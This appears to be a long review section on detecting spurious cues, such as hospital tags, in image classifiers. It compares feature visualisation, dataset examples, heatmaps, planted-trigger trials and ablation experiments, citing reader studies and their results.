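Both f and g reach their maximum of 1 when t and c are both 1, and their minimum of 0 when t and c are both 0. A perfect visualisation would therefore give the same picture for each unit, a bright tag beside a cloudy lung. But for a patient with a bright tag and clear lungs, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The auditor could not tell from the pictures which unit mainly detects the tag and which mainly detects disease.

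These units are affine functions (weighted sums plus a constant), far simpler than anything in the middle of a network. The table gives the results for the main kinds of function.

| What the auditor knows about the unit | Can predict its activation, even roughly | Can tell whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
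| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is convex, monotonic or piecewise affine | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |

Feature visualisation finds the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations. If the unit is treated as a black box, these two points don't constrain where other images fall between those extremes. If the unit's activation can change only slowly as the image changes (a small Lipschitz constant L), images close to the maximising image x_max must also have high activations. If the unit is a linear function of a single input, the two points determine it completely.

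The theorem concerns guarantees and the worst possible image, so it does not establish how often the pictures mislead people about units in ordinary trained networks. Auditors also have more information than Φ. Dataset examples give the activation on thousands of real images, and a few X-rays of healthy Northside patients would be enough to distinguish f from g. The proof is therefore a good reason to look beyond extreme activations, but a much weaker reason to stop making synthetic images.

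Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples. A model's owner can alter its visualisations without changing its normal behaviour, so an outside auditor should not rely on them alone.

### Choosing between two photographs

Few researchers had measured whether synthetic images help people understand units, though many had assumed so. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit in GoogLeNet and nine that activated it least, either all synthetic or all photographs. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more, a task on which guessing would score 50 per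 cent.

In the first experiment, ten people scored 82 per cent with synthetic images and 92 per cent with dataset examples, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the dataset examples. Without either, they scored close to chance. The researchers had included dataset examples only as a baseline for judging the synthetic images. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with scores of 72 per cent for synthetic images and 91 per cent for dataset examples.

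The two experiments also addressed some objections. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who did not. Participants scored only slightly higher on units picked for their clear visualisations than on random units, and the difference was not significant. When participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weak ones, they still did better with dataset examples (73 per cent) than with feature visualisations (64 per cent).

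The comparison arguably favours photographs, because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a unit behaves on real images, and a hospital certainly does. But the test photographs came from the two ends of the activation range, and participants could often succeed by matching general appearance. If a unit responds to dog fur, a participant who thinks it responds to dogs' eyes can still answer correctly by picking the photograph with a dog.

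### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

The main argument for synthetic images is that they separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, with 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a different part of each with a square. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

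| Pictures that the crowd workers saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Dataset examples, a mixture, or examples blurred except for one key patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Combining the two, as Olah and colleagues had suggested, was no better than using either alone. The two researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered scored 63 per cent without any help from the pictures, so the pictures added at most about four points.

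This is a poor result for the argument about causes, but the task had limits. The squares had a fixed size, so they could not cover an eye without also covering part of the face. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects. A tag unit would be an easy case, since covering the tag would remove most of the unit's activation and covering anything else would remove almost none. The rule about the main object would fail for such a unit, because the tag is not the main object in the X-ray. The reference images might therefore raise accuracy by much more than four points for a tag unit, but the study did not test one.

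### Larger and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether better networks than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, have clearer units. They repeated the two-photograph task for 767 units in nine networks. More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of their responses passed the quality checks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between about a million and 400 million images.

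Neither kind of growth helped. With dataset examples, people scored about 80 per cent for every network, and their scores for two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly lower than for GoogLeNet. Most differences between networks were not significant. Synthetic images were less helpful than dataset examples for every network tested with both. The researchers did not test synthetic images on vision transformers because they knew of no sound way to make them for those networks.

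Both ImageNet surveys chose networks like the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, which supports the surveys' choice, but dataset examples were far better even for this network.

The most worrying result came when Zimmermann and colleagues made a small change to the task for two networks. The two test photographs were originally among the most and least activating in the whole collection. They replaced these with slightly less extreme ones, taking the stronger photograph from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply with dataset examples and almost to chance with synthetic images. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, but little else about the unit.

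The fall might be smaller for a common cue. Few ImageNet photographs contain any given object, so a photograph at the 99th percentile of a unit's activation may show only a trace of the pattern. In an X-ray collection where half the images have a round tag, an X-ray at the 85th percentile of activation for a unit that detects the tag would still show the whole tag.

### Recent studies

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out whichever photograph resembled the weakly activating images.

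Earlier scores therefore overstate how well people understood the units, and by different amounts for different networks. The ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80, but the transformer is more than 26 points above its new baseline, while the ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own. The flaw does not explain the advantage of dataset examples over synthetic images, because Borowski and colleagues also found that advantage when they showed no weakly activating images.

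Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others in which participants could not answer by ruling out a wrong option. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine dataset examples and heatmaps for a feature together. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

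On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 86. Four foundation models of the same size, trained on broad data for many uses, scored between 71 and 80. People's descriptions of the foundation models' features were also less plausible, and descriptions of the same feature agreed less from person to person. Classification accuracy did not predict any of these scores, but six networks are too few to rule out a moderate link. Developers increasingly build medical classifiers on foundation models, so auditors may face pictures that are harder to interpret than the older studies suggest.

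Features tended to be more readable when their activity was concentrated in one part of the image. Readers should therefore recognise features for tags and drains more easily than features for grain, contrast and other properties of the whole picture. Colin and colleagues also left out features that were active on more than a tenth of all image patches. A feature for Northside's grain could be active on about half of the patches in the two-hospital collection, so a study with the same rule would have excluded it.

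Readers' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of the foundation models, although it came last for both clicking and agreement. The nine-network study had found a similar problem with synthetic images, where confident answers were more often right for two networks at most. With dataset examples, they were more often right for almost every network.

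Switching from single units to learned features seems to help. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reports three experiments with 560 people, who found features from dictionary methods, such as sparse autoencoders, easier to interpret than single units. The difference was clearest in the deepest layers, where an auditor would usually start.

Synthetic images may also be improving. In a multiple-choice test with 42 people, 95 per cent of answers were correct with VITAL's images for nine units inside a ResNet-50, compared with 89 and 87 per cent for the two older methods. But nine units are very few, and the test did not include dataset examples alone. Nobody has yet shown that the newer images beat this simple baseline, which outperformed the older ones.

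Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed an automatic score for how readable a unit's pictures are, and it correlates well with the results from human readers. An auditor could use such a score to find units whose pictures people are unlikely to understand, and test those by ablation instead.

### Reading pictures in an audit

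These studies give an auditor good reason to begin with dataset examples, which were more helpful than synthetic images on the two-photograph task and no worse on the covered-patch task. Synthetic images are worth adding when two properties always occur together in the collection, as the tag and the grain do at Northside. The reader studies did not test that situation, because ImageNet photographs vary enough that most patterns sometimes appear separately.

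Auditors should use a picture only to form a hypothesis, and then test it. Neuhaus and colleagues tested the cues they suspected were spurious on photographs that showed the cue without the object. Singla and Feizi's labels depend more on what crowd workers saw, so auditors should be more cautious about individual labels, especially where the vote was close.

An auditor can also test a guess before spending time on ablation. Someone else picks 20 X-rays from across a unit's activation range and hides the activations. If the auditor thinks the unit responds to round tags, they try to sort the X-rays into high and low activation by looking only for tags. If they can't, the guess is wrong or incomplete, however convincing the top nine images looked.

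Predicting activations is harder than noticing a hospital tag. The participants had to work out what randomly chosen units respond to, including many in early and middle layers, and then apply what they had learned to new photographs. An auditor looks at the units that matter most to a diagnosis and only has to notice something in the pictures that should not affect it. A wrong suspicion leads to one further test. On that view, scores of 70 or 80 per cent on random units could be compatible with finding most tags.

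X-rays could also make the task harder. Everyone who took part in these studies knew what dogs and flowers look like, and lay people did as well as experts. Few people can tell a faint chest drain from a skin fold, and even a radiologist may be unable to interpret a synthetic X-ray that blends ribs, tubes and shadows. Missing a cue is worse than suspecting one falsely, because no later test will correct the mistake. The reader studies don't show how often auditors would miss a cue, since none of them involved looking for a spurious cue.

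## Trials with planted cues, where the right answer is known

Researchers can plant a spurious cue to test directly whether a tool helps people find it. They add the cue to the training images of one class, train a network, and check that adding the cue to new images changes the predictions. They then see whether people given the tool's output notice the fault. Since the researchers know the cue, they can mark each answer right or wrong.

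The result depends heavily on what people know beforehand. Someone who already suspects hospital tags can compare X-rays with and without them. If the cue is unknown, as it may be in an audit, they have only the network and some images, and must think of the tag before they can test for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, point out that explanation tools have often succeeded on cues that someone already suspected.

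### A hospital tag on hand X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues planted cues in hand X-rays labelled by the child's stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue marked a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on images of children who had not reached puberty.

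They confirmed that a network relied on the cue with a spurious score:

score = P(the network predicts class j with the cue added, given that it did not predict j without it)

If a network assigns 100 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag switches 90 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

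They tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps from four methods. The second was TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in which the user collects images of a concept, finds the concept's direction in the network with a linear probe, and measures how quickly a class score rises along that direction. The third was a ranking of the training images by their influence on the network's error for one test image.

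The trial did not cover feature visualisation, dataset examples for a unit, or ablation. TCAV uses directions inside the network, but it measures a gradient and removes nothing. Training-image ranking shows real images, but selects them by their influence on one prediction, not by how strongly they activate a unit.

To score the heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

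| Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high value | Three of the methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on a tagged image, and an ideal map showing only the tag | The map reveals a known cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal networks on an untagged image | The map gives no warning of an unknown cue | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Spurious and normal networks on a tagged image | The map raises false alarms | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |

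The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the image contained one, but they also tended to highlight it for normal networks, which did not rely on it.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded from the second row that heatmaps would not alert anyone to an unknown cue. The numbers clearly support this only for guided backpropagation. The researchers describe values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two networks' maps differed quite a lot for the other three methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares explanations from networks with and without a planted cue, reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some methods may be effective for unknown cues. But an auditor usually has only one network, and an odd-looking map of an untagged X-ray does not reveal that the network relies on a tag.

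None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was the cue. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it also performed poorly on the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, TCAV's scores did not distinguish the spurious networks from the normal ones.

In the user study, 200 people judged whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers warned one of the two groups about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

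| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious network. Seeing heatmaps or TCAV scores still made people without a warning somewhat warier of it. They gave it a median rating of 3 and the normal network a median of 4. A developer would need more than this, because a rating of 3 neither keeps the network out of use nor identifies the cue.

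Heatmaps and training-image ranking both require the user to choose an image to explain, and someone who does not suspect the tag has no reason to choose a tagged X-ray. With dataset examples, the auditor chooses a unit instead, and the top images for a unit that responds to tags would show tags whether or not anyone suspected them. This is a good reason to expect dataset examples to do better on unknown cues, provided that the collection contains the cue, but the trial did not include dataset examples, so this expectation is untested there.

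### Heatmaps that highlight whatever stands out

The false alarms raise the question of whether heatmaps show what a network has learned or only what is conspicuous in the picture. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the collection. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

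Only the networks trained on the first version used the watermark as evidence for "dog". Their AUC was 0.92 on new photographs with the same link between watermark and dogs, and fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second version had an AUC of about 0.89 on every test set.

The researchers then made heatmaps of the same test photographs with and without the watermark, using five methods. For each map, they divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, regardless of how they had trained the network. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned from the first or the second version explained at most 3 per cent. A simple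 edge detector, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

Networks trained on the second version may have had a legitimate use for the watermark's pixels, because a network that detects the watermark can discount it and so identify the animal underneath more easily. This does not explain the maps from the third version, which gave the watermark the most importance of all even though those networks were trained on images without watermarks.

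Clark and colleagues used one standard type of convolutional network and left the heatmap methods at their default settings, so other combinations of network and settings might work better. Their spurious networks still recognised many cats and dogs by the animals themselves, and a network that relied entirely on the watermark might have produced more distinctive maps.

A heatmap that highlights a bright metal tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag. DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps were better evidence of reliance. Clark and colleagues tested only maps that divide up the credit for a prediction, so their finding does not carry over directly to the heatmaps in Singla and Feizi's ImageNet surveys, which show where a single unit is active.

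### Comparing three networks' heatmaps

If a conspicuous object appears in every network's heatmap, comparing several networks on the same image should cancel out much of its effect. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. They planted correlations in five image collections by choosing which images to include. In the chest X-ray training set, 90 per cent of patients with effusion were women and 90 per cent of those without it were men.

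The method needs two networks besides the one under audit. A reference network learns to detect effusion from balanced data, and another learns to predict the patient's sex. The researchers divide each heatmap into a grid and rank the squares by importance, which gives a list of ranks u for the audited network, v for the sex network and w for the reference network. They then calculate

shortcut alignment = corr(u − û, v − v̂)

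where û and v̂ are the best linear predictions of u and v from w. A high value means that the audited network and the sex network emphasise the same places for reasons that the reference network does not share. Finally, they group images with similar patterns and show the auditor typical examples and the error rate of each group.

In the chest X-rays, the areas linked to sex were around the breast shadow or below the lungs, and those linked to effusion were in the lungs. The researchers also used the groups to pick out the riskiest fifth of new images. In all five collections, that fifth contained substantially more than a fifth of the errors.

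But the auditor must already suspect sex as the cue and have enough labelled images to train the two extra networks. Achara and colleagues suggest finding candidate attributes by other means and then testing them one at a time. They also found that the method had more trouble with cues spread over the whole image, such as differences in staining or scanners.

### Twelve triggers in an ImageNet network

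Feature visualisation does not need images that contain the cue, so it could in principle find a cue that appears in none of the auditor's images. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting twelve triggers, also called trojans, in a ResNet-50. Each trigger makes the network give a particular wrong label.

| Kind of trigger | Triggers | Example | Success on test images |
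|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | Emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object already in the picture | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | Fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

To plant a patch or a style, the researchers altered and relabelled about one training image in 3,000. For an object cue, they only relabelled photographs that already contained the object, about one training image in 1,500. The object cues are the most similar to natural spurious cues.

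They compared nine methods of synthesising or assembling revealing images. Four were versions of feature visualisation, combining two ways of drawing the image with two targets. The target was either the output for the wrong label or ten units in the last layer before the outputs. Most of the other methods synthesised a patch that produces the wrong label when pasted into other photographs. One method, SNAFUE, then searched a large collection of real pictures for those that activate the network the same way the synthetic patches do.

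A thousand people took part, with 100 assigned to each of the nine methods and another 100 shown the images from all nine. For each trigger, they looked at ten images per method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5 per cent. The average score was below 50 per cent for each individual method. The four best methods were SNAFUE, two that draw patches with an image generator, and one version of feature visualisation aimed at the output. Feature visualisation with the Fourier parametrisation, which Olah and colleagues had popularised, showed no convincing success. No method was generally successful for style triggers. People who saw the images from all nine methods did slightly better than those who saw images from any one method, but the difference was not significant.

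These scores probably overstate how well people would find an unknown cue, because an auditor does not know which label to investigate and has no list of eight options that includes the right answer.

Visualising the ten inner units worked less well than visualising the output. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through several units together, and that many of the ten played little part in this. This is a problem for an auditor who plans to identify cues from synthetic images of single units. But the way they chose the units may also explain the result. They doubled each unit's activation on ordinary photographs and kept the ten units that raised the output most. A unit that responds only to the trigger would have an activation close to zero on these photographs, so doubling it would barely change the output. An auditor whose collection includes tagged X-rays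 would be more likely to shortlist the tag unit.

The researchers did not test dataset examples because they wanted methods that work without pictures of the trigger. They gave 16 heatmap methods images that contained the patches, and most struggled to mark the patch better than an edge detector did. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. It makes a series of edits to the image, covering one part at a time, and measures how the prediction changes.

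SNAFUE also found faults that nobody had planted. For example, pasting a picture of a young child into a photograph of a tandem bicycle could make a network label it "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute this to bias in the training data, which presumably contained many tricycles with children on them.

### Four secret triggers

The network also contained four object triggers that the researchers kept secret for a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Entrants could use any method to work out which objects made the network answer "lawn mower", "drum", "coho salmon" and "punching bag". The objects were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and each worked on only 18 to 40 per cent of images.

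| Method | Secret triggers found | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | 4 | None |
| RFLA-Gen2 | 4 | None |
| Prototype Generation | 3 | Christmas tree for potted plant |
| FEUD | 3 | Basket for carrot |
| SNAFUE | 1 | Barrel, white dog, boxing gloves |

The entrants had no list of options to choose from, so this trial comes much closer to finding an unknown cue. Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualisation that adjusts the pixels directly and rewards variety, led to three correct answers out of four, which is among the best results for feature visualisation in any of these trials. However, its designers warned that a class's ordinary features tend to appear in the images in place of the trigger.

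Both methods that found all four triggers relied on comparing the suspect network with a clean one that had no triggers. TextCAVs turns words into directions inside the network, then lists the words that affect the suspect network more than the clean one. RFLA-Gen2 synthesises patches and looks for classes that only the suspect network confuses. A hospital that buys a classifier rarely has a clean version to compare it with, and if it had one, it could use that version instead.

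RFLA-Gen2 beat the earlier record of 49 per cent on the original twelve triggers. Between them, the two rounds of methods helped people find every patch and every object, but the styles remained hard to find. A style affects the whole picture, as contrast and grain do on X-rays, so this is consistent with the failures on Adebayo and colleagues' blurred background.

### How planted cues differ from real ones

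Planted cues are usually more obvious than natural ones. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the public would recognise easily, and note that planting tends to link the trigger to the label unusually strongly. Real faults may therefore be harder to find. Adebayo and colleagues kept only networks whose predictions the cue changed more than 85 per cent of the time. By contrast, the pneumothorax models that relied on chest drains also used other signs. Clark and colleagues add that a conspicuous planted cue can make a heatmap method look better than it is, because the method would have highlighted the cue anyway. They call for tests with cues that blend into the picture.

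The three cues and 16 triggers planted in these trials are too few to estimate what share of real cues an audit would find. Researchers also generally plant cues independently of everything else in the image, whereas a real hospital's tag appears alongside differences in scanner, staff and patients. An auditor who finds one of these cues may stop before finding the others.

For these reasons, a failure on a planted cue is often more informative than a success. If people cannot find a bold cue that controls most predictions, they will probably not find a faint one. The twelve triggers are a partial exception because they were rare. An auditor would see tags on half of the pooled X-rays from Northside and Southside, but could look through thousands of ordinary photographs without seeing a green star on a wallet.

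### Searching with thousands of words

One can look for unknown cues by testing enough candidates that the real one is likely to be among them. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this for models that take pictures and text and answer in text. Their method, Visual Concept Ranking, has four steps.

1. A separate model that matches pictures to text, such as CLIP, scores how well each word in a long list fits each image. The list can contain 20,000 common English words.
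2. For each word k, a linear regression predicts these scores from the audited model's activations. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give the word's direction vₖ.
3. The method measures how much the model's answer S, such as its log-probability for "malignant", changes along that direction, averaged over N images: ψₖ = (1/N) Σ ⟨∇S(aᵢ), vₖ⟩. Here aᵢ is the list of activations for image i, and ∇S is the gradient of the answer.
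4. The method repeats all this on random resamples of the images and keeps the words whose effect is consistently positive or negative. With K words, it requires p < 0.05/K, so that a long list does not produce many chance findings.

Like ablation, the third step tests how the answer depends on a direction, but it measures the effect of a very small change instead of removing anything.

Janizek and colleagues tested the method on OpenFlamingo models that they had fine-tuned on simple drawings. Each drawing could contain a reliable feature A and a spurious feature B, such as a square and a circle. In training, A appeared in every positive image and no negative one, while B appeared in 10 per cent of positive images and 90 per cent of negative ones. The models should therefore have learned to treat B as evidence against the positive label. The researchers reversed this link in the audit images,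 where B appeared in 80 per cent of positive images and 20 per cent of negative ones.

Across 60 trained models, Visual Concept Ranking correctly gave B a negative effect 92 per cent of the time. A correlational method, which only compared the word scores with the model's answers, did so 18 per cent of the time. The correlational method failed because the models still used A to get most answers right, and B now accompanied the positive answers. For the same reason, a correlational method would wrongly report that a sound pneumonia detector at Northside and Southside relied on the round tag.

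In calculating the 92 per cent, the researchers counted a negative effect as correct for every model, even though a model could have ignored B, since A alone predicted the label perfectly. When the audit images had the same correlations as the training images, the correlational method did slightly better. The words can also be unexpected. For hollow and filled shapes, "loops" and "spots" stood out, and the researchers adopted these names after seeing the results.

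In a wider test with eight pairs of features, the method's scores agreed well with the measured effects for six pairs, but not for the two that concerned position (left and right, top and bottom). An auditor might therefore use it to find a round metal tag, but would probably miss a model that relied on which corner the tag was in. Janizek and colleagues prefer heatmaps for such cues. But heatmaps readily highlight bright objects, so it would be safer to move the tag to another corner and compare the model's scores.

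They then looked for cues that nobody had planted. When they asked a model whether skin lesions were malignant, the influential words included "tattoo" and "purpura", a kind of purple rash. The images that best matched these words showed blue and purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy, rather than tattoos or purpura. When the researchers added purple dots to generated pictures of healthy skin, the model's score for "malignant" rose. On lighter skin, the dots lost this effect when the prompt included worked examples, as the method had predicted. The words alone would have been misleading, and the researchers needed real images to identify the cue and edited ones to confirm it.

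Janizek and colleagues had a model classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, using 400 images from CheXpert and about 10,000 words. One of the top concepts was "wiring", and the images that best matched it showed pacemaker wires, heart-monitor leads and other devices, which are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. The researchers did not edit these X-rays, so the evidence that the model relies on wires is weaker than the evidence for ink. An auditor could test this by adding monitor leads to normal X-rays and checking whether the model then classifies them as abnormal.

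## Removing the cue inside the model: ablation experiments

If a network relies on a spurious cue, ablating the units or directions that carry the cue should reduce the mistakes it causes. Several experiments on everyday photographs have found this reduction. An experiment on chest X-rays did not, but its result is hard to interpret.

### Units that respond to printed text

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. They printed the correct class name in the top-left corner of half of these training images. On the test images they printed a random class name, which was usually wrong. The network's accuracy was 69.9 per cent on images without the misleading text and 58.8 per cent with it.

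To find the units responsible, they used MILAN, their method for describing units in words. It takes the 15 images that activate a unit most, marks the active regions, and searches for the description d that maximises

log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

where E is the set of marked images. The first term is high if people would be likely to describe those regions as d. The second penalises vague descriptions that would suit almost any unit. Two trained models estimate these probabilities from 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for about 20,000 units in other networks.

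MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 units examined contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers removed each of these units on its own and recorded how much accuracy fell on images without misleading text. They then deleted the units cumulatively, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least. Deleting 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, which recovered 44 per cent of the accuracy lost to misleading text. When they ranked and deleted units in the same way from the full set, regardless of description, accuracy rose by less than one point.

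An auditor might get a smaller gain, because the researchers used misleading images to decide how many units to delete. Without those images, the gain was 3.1 points. The order in which they deleted units may also have limited the gain. They deleted the least important units first, but they measured importance on images where any printed name was correct. The text units that the network relied on most would therefore have looked important and been among the last deleted.

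### Location heads in CLIP

Vision transformers pass information between patches of an image through attention heads. Each head gives every patch a weight, called its attention, and the weights sum to 1. The head then combines information from the patches in proportion to their weights.

CLIP, which matches pictures to text, often uses a vision transformer for the pictures. It can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with captions such as "An image of a landbird" and choosing the closest. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that CLIP's final description of an image, M(I), is a sum:

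M(I) = Σ cₗ,ₕ(I) + other terms

Here cₗ,ₕ(I) is the direct contribution of head h in layer l. Each contribution is a vector in the same space as CLIP's caption embeddings, so captions can describe it. For each head in the last four layers, the researchers searched a pool of 3,498 captions for those that accounted for most of the variation in the head's contribution. The captions for one head named Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul, so the researchers labelled it a location head.

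They then replaced the contributions of all the location heads with their averages and tested CLIP on the birds that Sagawa and colleagues had pasted onto land and water backgrounds. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result. The table gives the worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| CLIP model | Original | Location heads ablated | Random heads ablated, best of five |
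|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

The rise from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent is large, but the control showed that 10 of those 25 points could also come from ablating a lucky choice of random heads. The largest model improved by only 6.1 points. The method removes only what a head contributes directly to the final sum, so any information about the background that reached the sum through later layers remained.

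Captions like those of Gandelsman and colleagues also do not make entirely clear what an ablation removes. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) reports that some parts of CLIP's heads encode the association between a background and a kind of bird, while others encode only the background, and the captions do not distinguish the two. Ablating the association would remove the fault, but ablating the background itself could also harm tasks that require recognising places.

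Printed text can also mislead CLIP, and ablation has worked well against this problem. In *Dyslexify* (2025), ablating attention heads that transmit information about text made CLIP models much more robust to misleading words, and the method also helped with medical models. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a gentler change, which shifts such heads' attention away from the image patches. Across five versions of CLIP, it improved accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 46.9 per cent and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1 per cent.

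### One feature for each class

A single feature from a sparse autoencoder can sometimes account for much of a cue's effect. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested this on seven ImageNet classes with cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported, such as graffiti for "freight car". For each class, the researchers took one image that contained the cue and traced the class score back through the features in each layer. They estimated the importance of a link from feature u to a later feature d as

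I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the class score and u′ is the median activation of u. For example, suppose u is 2 above its median, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises the score by 0.3. The link then contributes about 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.3 to the score.

The main "freight car" feature drew on three earlier features, which responded to graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers ablated the graffiti feature and the corresponding cue feature in each of the other classes, then measured how well the network separated photographs of the object from photographs of the cue alone. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. SpuFix, which Neuhaus and colleagues had built from all the training images of each class, reached an AUC of 0.917, so ablating one feature per class, each found from one image, gave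 about four-fifths of SpuFix's improvement.

The researchers knew which cue to look for in each class, and someone had to recognise it among the features. An auditor of an X-ray model would have to recognise the cue without knowing it in advance. The result still shows that a vision transformer can represent a cue compactly enough for a very small ablation to work.

### A head that attends to corner text

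In October 2026, Muhumuza and Kalenzi described an attention head that seemed to be a clear case of a spurious cue in medical images. They gave 200 chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection to ViT-Base, a vision transformer with 144 heads trained only on everyday photographs. On one X-ray with "D CLINO" stamped in a corner, the head they call L8H10 placed 34.6 per cent of its attention on a single patch. An even spread across the image's 196 patches would give each about 0.5 per cent. No other head placed more than 12.4 per cent on one patch.

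For each X-ray, they divided the head's average attention to the nine patches in the top-left corner by its average attention to a central block of 36 patches. They counted an image as affected if this ratio was above 2, which it was for 123 images (62 per cent). The ratio averaged 57.5 in the affected images and 0.77 in the others. It overstates the effect, because attention to the central block was often close to zero. In affected images the corner received about 15 per cent of the head's attention, compared with the 4.6 per cent it would receive if attention were spread evenly.

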